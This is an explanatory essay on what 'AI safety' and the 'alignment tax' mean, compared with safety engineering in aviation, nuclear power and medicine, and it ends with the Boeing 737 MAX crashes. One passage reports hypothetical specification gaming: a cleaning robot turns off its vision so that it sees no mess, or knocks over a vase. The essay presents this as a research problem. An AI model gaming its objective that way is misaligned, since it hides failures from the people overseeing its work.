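# AI safety, safety engineering and the alignment tax

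## What "safety", "alignment" and "alignment tax" mean

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, much of the work called safety is alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers or users intend. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine used the word "safety" long before such models existed. They apply it to a whole system in a particular use, including the people who operate it and the place where it runs. Critics say the companies have adopted the word without the discipline behind it. A related argument is about the "alignment tax", the disadvantage of having an aligned or safeguarded model instead of the best available alternative. Estimates range from a serious disadvantage to a net benefit, partly because people use the term for different measurements.

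### Hazard, risk and safety

*System Safety*, an entry by Fairley, Pyster and Squires in an online systems engineering reference, defines safety in the most general sense as freedom from harm. Hardly any useful machine meets that standard, so engineers consider hazards and risks. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as a worn brake line. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A worn brake line is a large risk on a school bus but almost none on a car in a museum, so an engineer asked whether a part is safe will usually ask what it is for.

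The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012) sets out the US military's routine for managing hazards. The people running a programme identify its hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, choose measures against it, carry them out and check that they worked. They eliminate the hazard where they can and otherwise reduce the risk. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts the remaining risk. The standard defines "acceptable risk" as risk that this authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. A system can therefore be safe in the engineers' sense and still sometimes hurt people, provided that someone looked for the risk and the authority accepted it. Cost is also part of the definition, since engineers pursue acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost".

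### How a base model becomes an assistant

Much alignment work happens in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant or an agent (a model that takes actions, such as running code). The raw or "base" model has learned only to predict the next piece of text, from enormous quantities of writing. Given a question, it may answer or may produce five more questions, because lists of questions also appear on the internet. In supervised fine-tuning, developers have people write good answers to sample prompts and train the model to imitate them. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and people pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer, and they adjust the assistant by trial and error so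 that its answers score higher. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that RLHF is useful because people find it easier to judge an answer to a complex request than to write a good one.

Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful or unintended behaviour. If the people who compare a model's answers prefer a refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse such requests. The same training method makes the model helpful, so it is hard to separate safety training from ordinary product development.

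### From superintelligence to company teams

The use of "AI safety" to mean alignment goes back to people who worried about machines far more capable than any that existed. The best-known statement of this worry is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Two research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, worked on the same questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the usual argument that, as AI systems grow more capable, they will pursue longer-range goals with less supervision, and that those goals will probably conflict with human interests, if only because more resources help with almost any goal. On this view, the main hazard is the system's own goals, and making it safe mostly means giving it the right ones, so "safety" and "alignment" mean nearly the same thing.

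Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the term into mainstream machine learning with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took a more practical approach. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system, and noted that public discussions often called this risk "AI safety". They thought talk of superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, and used an office-cleaning robot as their running example. With a badly chosen objective, the robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. If people can check its work only occasionally, it might throw out somebody's phone along with the candy wrappers. It might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while learning by experiment, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous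 in a factory.

In each of these cases, the machine did something other than what its designer wanted, which is very close to a definition of misalignment. It also limits what "safety" covers. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse as related topics outside their five research problems. They also knew of the older discipline of safety engineering, but treated it as a separate field. They listed the engineers who had formally verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system as a neighbouring community, and remarked that such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

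Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote the paper, went on to do this work inside companies. Amodei now runs Anthropic. Christiano finished a doctorate in 2017, joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to the introduction to an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) described AI safety as a field concerned with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly able as a person, and called the 2016 paper the field's landmark. That choice is a little odd, because Amodei and colleagues had tried hard to keep their discussion to office robots.

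Other researchers used "safety" more broadly. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues treated alignment as one of four open safety problems, alongside robustness, monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which discusses their list, also explains why AI researchers could not simply adopt the methods of software safety engineering. Those methods rely on people having written the program's control structure explicitly, whereas a neural network learns its own and stores it in numerical weights that nobody can readily interpret. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that the definitions researchers and institutes write down are mostly broad and cover any effort to prevent harm from AI. They argue that in practice the same community often treats work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. They would like the community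 to act on its broad definition, whereas the engineers' complaint is that the companies misuse the word.

"Alignment" also has several definitions. Some require only that a model do what its developers or users intend, while others add human values. A model that does whatever its user asks could meet the narrower definitions but fail the broader ones. The position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three concepts of alignment in the machine learning literature and argues that a realistic measure can advance one while setting back another.

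OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes alignment as the work of making AI systems "behave as intended" and stay "responsive to human oversight". It lists alignment as one of three safeguards. Monitoring detects concerning behaviour so that staff can respond, alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security measures limit what the systems can reach. By then, OpenAI had slowed its training after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and after early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking ability.

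By November the list had grown to four layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment), safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. OpenAI added that in the research phase it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depended heavily on security and sandboxing. This approach resembles safety engineering in assuming that any one component may fail. At OpenAI, at least, safety no longer means only alignment, although alignment is the only item on either list that works by changing the model's dispositions.

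### Where "alignment tax" comes from

The earliest recorded use of "alignment tax" is in a talk Christiano gave on 29 August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in San Francisco. Wiktionary's entry for the term quotes the passage. Christiano described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent. He used the term for the gap between them, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI.

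Two years before the talk, Yudkowsky argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest ways of working. He expected a careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. His analogies came largely from older kinds of engineering, such as work on space probes, hospital equipment and nuclear power plants. On this evidence, the idea is Yudkowsky's, and Christiano is the first person on record to have used the phrase.

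The two had already differed in how they measured the tax, moving from time to competence. Machine learning researchers narrowed the meaning further. Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021, and Long Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, used "alignment tax" mainly for lower performance on standard tests after alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid such a tax because it gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

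The term is also still used broadly. In the Alignment Forum's entry on it, markovial and Dakara count developer time, computing and lost performance as part of the tax, not only money. They note that the loss of performance could range from none, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to all of it. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes: persuade or coordinate developers to accept it, or reduce it by improving the technical methods.

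### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, separated three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax exists when the aligned model does worse at something than an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

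Leike gave rough figures for each. He guessed that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, cost about 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. He thought most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. Aligning GPT-3 had taken about nine months, but by the time he wrote, the process would take under three because his colleagues could reuse data and code. He did not expect this saving to last, because more capable models would do work that people struggle to evaluate, and aligning them would require methods still under development.

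Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by how much more computing the aligned model needs, when in use, to get back to the old score. If a developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. In his other example, a developer generates four answers on a tenth of tasks, which he counts as a 40% tax. The arithmetic gives 30%, since nine tenths of the work uses the same computing as before and the remaining tenth uses four times as much, for a total of 1.3 times the original.

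How much an alignment tax matters depends on how the AI system is used. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers easily. He was much less worried about a tax on AI systems that do alignment research inside a company. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of the budget, and delay would be the greater worry.

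He also thought that standard benchmarks missed an advantage of the models. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a base GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. By that measure the performance tax was well below zero, at least before counting any legitimate requests that a safeguarded model refuses. Alignment work has a negative alignment tax when it makes a model more useful or more capable.

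### The usual formula

Most published measurements concern performance and consist of a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. If a model scores 70 before safety training, the tax is 3 points if it scores 67 afterwards and −2 if it scores 72. The tax also depends on which "before" model the researchers choose. Sun and colleagues, for instance, define the tax from a pretrained model but ran their experiments on models that other companies had already post-trained into assistants.

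Young (2026) knew of no mathematical theory behind such subtractions, and *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* proposes one. A neural network represents its input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that "safer" and "more capable" each correspond to a direction in that space. For a single capability, the tax rate τ is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. At a right angle, τ is 0, and developers can make the model safer without changing the capability. At 60 degrees, τ is 0.25, and the largest safety gain that leaves the capability unchanged is √(1 − 0.25), or about 87%, of what the same amount of training could achieve without that restriction.

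Squaring discards the sign, so the rate is 1 both when the two directions are opposed, and every gain in safety reduces capability, and when they coincide, and safety and capability improve together. Young describes a rate of 1 only as a loss, although a later result in the same paper allows for a negative tax.

Both the subtraction and the geometry measure only performance, so they leave out Leike's development and time-to-deployment taxes. A company could spend nine months and a large budget on alignment and still correctly report a tax of zero by either measure, as long as its model lost no points on any test.

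## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine show that a system is safe

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine expect a developer to show that a particular product, in a particular use, carries no more risk than someone with authority has agreed to accept. They do not judge safety by comparing two test scores. The three industries gather very different evidence but follow much the same procedure.

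### The common procedure

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) breaks the procedure for critical systems such as flight controls into eight steps. Engineers begin by describing the system's surroundings. For an autopilot, these include the rest of the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors with all the ways they can fail. The engineers then write down what effect the autopilot should have, such as keeping the aircraft within a certain range of altitudes, without specifying how it will do so.

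Next, engineers look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command. For each hazard they write safety requirements, which limit how often it may occur and may call for a backup. They also check that the requirements cover every hazard. This is hard because a remedy can introduce a new hazard. If they add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay, for example, they must also consider what happens when that system fails. They repeat these steps until the list of hazards stops changing.

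They specify how the system will work only after doing this. They then build it and verify by review, analysis and testing that it meets the requirements. Finally, they assemble the evidence into an argument, called a safety case or assurance case, that helps someone decide whether to let the system into service.

The work continues after that decision, because service experience can prove the analysis wrong. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration tells manufacturers who want to reuse approved software to examine its history on earlier aircraft. They must have a plan to resolve any safety problems they find.

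Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software alone, because safety depends on where and how a system is used. The FAA assesses software as part of a specific function on a specific aircraft.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The procedure needs a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act, and engineering alone cannot set one. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, tried to infer from accident statistics how much risk people already accept. In a 1969 article in *Science*, he estimated that the public tolerates roughly a thousand times more risk from activities it chooses, such as skiing, than from equally beneficial ones it does not choose.

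For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year (one in 10,000), which he took to be the risk in routine living, and a lower design target of 10⁻⁸. Both figures come from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), which also mistakenly gives the lower one as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, when 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million.

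Starr also saw that people value risks in conflicting ways. Engineers now distinguish individual risk, the yearly probability that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. A plant that kills one neighbour every year and a plant that kills a hundred in one accident each century both average one death a year, but a society may well tolerate only one of them. When advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted trial safety goals in 1980, they gave extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

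Starr thought that in a democracy, the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and society's representatives decide whether to accept it. The history is more mixed than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest when they write that US thresholds have largely come from broad democratic deliberation. Aviation's best-known number came from officials' rough calculations about Concorde. But the NRC did publish its proposed goals for public comment and revise them over several years, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace Britain's approach to tolerable risk to a public inquiry into nuclear safety.

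### Aviation

In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, and concluded that such hazards should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard together, which proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally:

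$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts this history and still uses the result. The limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophe every ten million hours on average. The FAA adds that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

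The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often. The table shows these limits beside the software levels in DO-178C, the industry guidance on airborne software that the FAA accepts as one way to meet its rules. The last column gives the number of objectives that developers must satisfy at each level, as counted in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
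|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E | 0 |

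The FAA requires more than a good calculation. It tells manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and with narrow exceptions it forbids designs in which one such failure would be catastrophic, however improbable the failure is. It also rejects a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure does happen. The FAA does not think anyone can yet put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics, so manufacturers have to show, sometimes in a simulator, that the crew would notice a warning and have time to act on it.

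Software needs different treatment because, as the FAA notes, nobody can test every state of a complex system. DO-178C therefore regulates how developers work, and requires more evidence where a fault could do more harm. It sets no objectives for level E. Even at level D, the lowest level with any objectives, developers must trace the software's requirements back to those of the larger system, and test that the finished code meets the software requirements and runs properly on the aircraft's own computer.

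In *Explicate '78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the argument that connects all this work to safety. They found that in many places neither DO-178C nor its supporting material explains why meeting a set of objectives is sufficient. They also found that the guidance relies heavily on a separate safety process to get the system's requirements right. If that process goes wrong, software can meet all its written requirements and still not do its job.

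The FAA combines these assessments in type certification, its approval of an aircraft's design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the path from application to production into seven phases. After the initial paperwork, the agency sets the rules the design must meet, including special conditions for novel features. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. The FAA issues the type certificate after a factory audit and a long series of ground and flight tests. A separate production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build the same aircraft repeatedly.

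The FAA has more than 1,300 staff in its certification service, but it delegates some of the checking to approved employees of the manufacturers, whom it oversees. A new aircraft type takes five to nine years to certify.

### Fault trees and common causes

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no test programme could directly confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers instead calculate the probability of a rare accident from the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure. They often use a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and the failures that could cause it below. If any one of several failures could cause the accident, the engineer joins them with an "or" and adds their probabilities, which is approximately correct when the failures are rare. If all the failures must happen together, the engineer joins them with an "and"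 and multiplies their probabilities, provided that the failures are independent.

Suppose that a pump fills a chemical tank, and that two protections stand between a high liquid level and a spill: a switch that turns off the pump and a valve that closes the inlet. Each fails once in every 1,000 demands. The tank overflows only if both fail, so the probability per demand is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$$

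If the level gets too high once a year, the tank should overflow about once in a million years.

Now suppose that the switch and the valve both rely on the same level sensor, and that faults in this sensor account for a tenth of each protection's failures. The sensor disables both protections once in 10,000 demands, while the remaining failures are still independent:

$$10^{-4} + (0.9 \times 10^{-3})^2 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-4}$$

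The tank will now overflow about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as before. A third protection connected to the same sensor would hardly help, because the sensor already accounts for about 99% of the risk, so it would be better to add a second sensor.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and looking for such causes takes up much of an aircraft safety assessment. The FAA's examples include small fires, leaking fluids, loss of electrical power and design errors. If a manufacturer cannot show that two failures are independent, the agency treats them as a single failure, which its rules do not allow to be catastrophic. Analysts also check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. A backup of a different design helps too, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it is very hard to say how much, because the two designs may still fail together.

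A protection can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA tells manufacturers to eliminate, where practical, hidden failures that could contribute to a serious accident. For the rest, one accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would therefore need a check at least every 100 hours.

Chemical plants, railways and other industries use a shared scale for protections of this kind. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by the probability of a dangerous failure. It uses one measure for protections that act only when something goes wrong and another for functions in constant use.

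| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each protection on the tank is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Calculated as independent, the pair exceeds the SIL 4 requirement. With the shared sensor, the pair narrowly misses SIL 4 and is a hundred times more likely to fail than first calculated.

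### Nuclear power

US regulators originally had no way to calculate a reactor's risk, so they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and required designs that could withstand them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates the first method for calculating the risk of ordinary commercial reactors to its *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with events that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside power. Analysts follow each event through the safety systems that should respond, use fault trees to estimate how often those systems fail, and add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in a damaged core.

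The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave this work new urgency. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) follows the accident's influence on risk assessment up to the commission's policy statement on the method in 1995. The official investigation of the accident had told the NRC to explain better what it considered safe enough, and in 1986 the commission adopted two numerical objectives:

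- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

These objectives are hard to apply to a pump or a valve, so the NRC also uses simpler benchmarks. The best known is a probability of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The commission called it "very useful" in 1990, and NRC (1997), a staff draft of guidance on decisions about individual plants, used it again. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a hundred reactors would have one damaged core per century on average. If outside power failed once in ten years, and two protections that shared a cause of failure, as with the tank, both failed once in every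 10,000 times they were needed, that sequence alone would account for a tenth of the benchmark rate. The NRC's advisory committee supported limiting any single issue to roughly that share.

The NRC presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the regulations. The core-damage figure is not a condition of a licence, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether the regulations are good enough. The commission had several reasons to be cautious about the numbers. It left sabotage out of the 1983 version of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk, and in 1990 it described how well people run a plant as a major uncertainty that it could not quantify in the same way.

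One of its targets proved unworkable. In 1986 the commission proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large". Its staff spent years on a definition and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter at that frequency than the health objectives it was meant to serve. They proposed relying on the core-damage benchmark and a limit on how often the containment building may fail once a core is damaged. For existing plants, the advisory committee put that limit at 1 in 10.

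The two limits reflect defence in depth, the practice of placing several different barriers between a fault and the public. Engineers design the reactor conservatively to prevent accidents, and enclose it in a containment building in case one happens anyway. Operators also favour sites with few people nearby and prepare emergency plans. In 1980 the NRC's advisers did not want to rely on prevention alone, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made it difficult to show with much confidence that a core would melt far less than once in 10,000 years.

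### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that fault trees miss many modern accidents because they usually begin with something that breaks. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the landing legs had most likely produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent, which the software treated as a landing, shutting off the engines while the craft was still in the air. If so, the legs and the software both worked as their designers expected, since the legs were known to produce such signals and the software's requirements allowed it to treat one as a landing.

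Leveson concludes that safety, unlike the reliability of individual parts, is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. In her model, an accident happens when these controllers fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because one of them misunderstands the system's state. Analysts using her method of hazard analysis examine each command that a person or computer can give and ask whether harm could result if the command is not given, is given in the wrong circumstances, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

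Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to build software as specified, and that all have come from mistakes in working out what the system should do. This claim is too broad unless it is limited to accidents involving airborne software, since aircraft also crash through pilot error. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down on a reading from one sensor. After two crashes killed 346 people, investigators found that false readings had triggered MCAS. A part failed in those accidents, but the greater fault was a design that let one bad sensor push the nose down. The FAA had spent about five years certifying the aircraft, and FAA pilots had tested MCAS in flight.

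Leveson's analysis does not produce a probability, so it cannot show by itself that a design meets a limit of 10⁻⁹. A fault tree can produce one, but an engineer has no sensible failure rate to enter for a requirement that is wrong. The FAA already asks manufacturers to consider errors in requirements, and a careful manufacturer would use both methods.

### Medicine

Pharmacologists test a new drug on people in stages because they cannot predict its effects by adding up the failure rates of the body's parts. After laboratory and animal studies, researchers give the drug to a few dozen volunteers in phase 1, mainly to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works, usually in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment by randomly assigning hundreds or thousands of patients to one or the other.

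The regulator then asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated group of patients. It may approve a cancer drug that makes most patients ill and kills a few, because the untreated disease would kill more. The same drug would be unacceptable for hay fever. This weighing of benefits against risks is the clearest difference from aviation and nuclear power. Patients bear the risk of a drug but also receive most of its benefit, and they can usually refuse it. People who live near a reactor have much less choice, so the NRC wants them to bear no significant additional risk, although it does compare nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity.

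Trials are also too small to find rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no such death. Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects after approval and can add warnings or withdraw the drug. Everyone in medicine expects to learn of some harms only after a product is on sale, whereas in aviation the analysis is supposed to rule out catastrophic failures before the first passenger boards.

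Under the international standard ISO 14971, the manufacturer of a medical device identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, reduces the risks and then monitors the device in use. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer should first change the design, then add guards or alarms, and rely on warnings last. A companion standard, IEC 62304, sorts software into class A if a failure could not lead to injury, class B if it could lead to a minor injury, and class C if it could lead to serious injury or death. When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, which avoids argument about how likely failure is.

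Under ISO 14971, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of regulations and the state of the art. The standard has no numerical limit equivalent to aviation's 10⁻⁹. If a risk still exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefit outweighs it, whereas the FAA's probability limits stay the same however useful the aircraft is.

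## The case that AI companies misuse the word "safety"

Safety engineers in older industries begin with the harm a product could do in a particular use. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI developers begin with what they want a model to do, and call it "safety" when the model does it. She makes a strong case that this confuses a model doing what its developers want with a model being safe to use. She and others also accuse the companies of blurring the meaning of "safety" for their own benefit, but the evidence for that is weaker.

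### Requirements and safety

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, builds her argument from ordinary engineering terms. A system requirement states what a system should do to satisfy the people it is for. Value alignment, in the machine learning definition she uses, means designing an AI system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. She reasons that what people intend and need is a matter of human values, so alignment is one kind of system requirement. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or the natural environment. A system can cause such harm whether it meets its requirements perfectly or fails to meet them. Evidence that a model does what its developers intended therefore cannot show, by itself, that the model is safe.

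Her example is a self-driving car with a system requirement to get into the correct lane for its next turn. A related safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate is gentle and would take about seven seconds to stop a car doing 50 km/h. A car that swerved in front of a motorcyclist to make its turn would meet the system requirement but break the safety requirement. In heavy traffic, a car that obeyed the safety requirement might have to miss its turn. To arrive at the safety requirement, engineers have to look beyond the turn itself and ask who else is on the road and what a lane change could do to them.

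An alignment researcher might answer that the passengers do not want to hit a motorcyclist either, so a properly aligned car would obey both rules. Many researchers do include avoiding harm in alignment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes safety and alignment research together as the effort to ensure that AI systems do not cause harm. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey, counts 32 papers that define alignment as a set of safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests even when users try to trick the model.

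Khlaaf anticipated this answer. Even if developers write harm avoidance into a model's values, she argues, someone still has to assess the risks, because well-meant specifications produce hazards nobody thought of. The 2026 survey gives her some support. Researchers in the papers it covers often take their standards of harm from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suit a different population or use. Their list of harms doesn't come from studying what could go wrong where people will use the model.

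She goes too far in adding that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. In her own method, an assessor lists hazards, chooses measures that reduce each risk and turns them into safety requirements. If one hazard is that a model will explain how to make nerve gas, training the model to refuse is such a measure, like a guard on a machine. That training is safety work as long as somebody has identified the hazard and checks whether the risk has fallen.

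### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a good test of Khlaaf's distinction, because most of the equipment involved did what Boeing had designed it to do. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS, software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air becomes too high. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, a high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle sensors could trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

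In October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but not fully at the end, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by about 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

The sensor on the Lion Air flight was certainly faulty. A repair firm in Florida had miscalibrated it, and there were strong signs that the airline's mechanics had not tested it after fitting it, according to the news site Malaysiakini's report on the Indonesian investigators' findings. The software that received the bad reading worked. It repeatedly commanded the nose down because the reading was high and stayed high.

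Boeing's analysts had identified the hazard that MCAS would activate when it should not, and rated it "major". The FAA lets a major failure happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing chose this rating because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and assessing how pilots responded.

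But Boeing never simulated the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, its bad reading triggered MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The pilots had to find the right procedure in the middle of all this. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

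In fault-tree terms, Boeing counted on the pilots as a second protection against a bad command. But the sensor that produced the command also produced the distractions, so the second protection was not independent of the failure it was meant to catch. If Boeing had rated the hazard as catastrophic, the design would have conflicted with the FAA's rule against depending on any single part. According to the Indonesian report, which AirInsight quotes, the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

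Boeing's assumption about pilots had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the stabiliser's motor and flew to their destination, trimming the aircraft by hand. But the rating depended on every crew reacting well, and crews varied in how they reacted.

The process around the analysis was also poor. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how Boeing extended MCAS during development but did not consistently update its hazard assessments to match. A description of MCAS was removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA group that judged what training pilots needed did not fully know about the system. The panel's chair, Christopher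 Hart, warned that as systems grow more complex, an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

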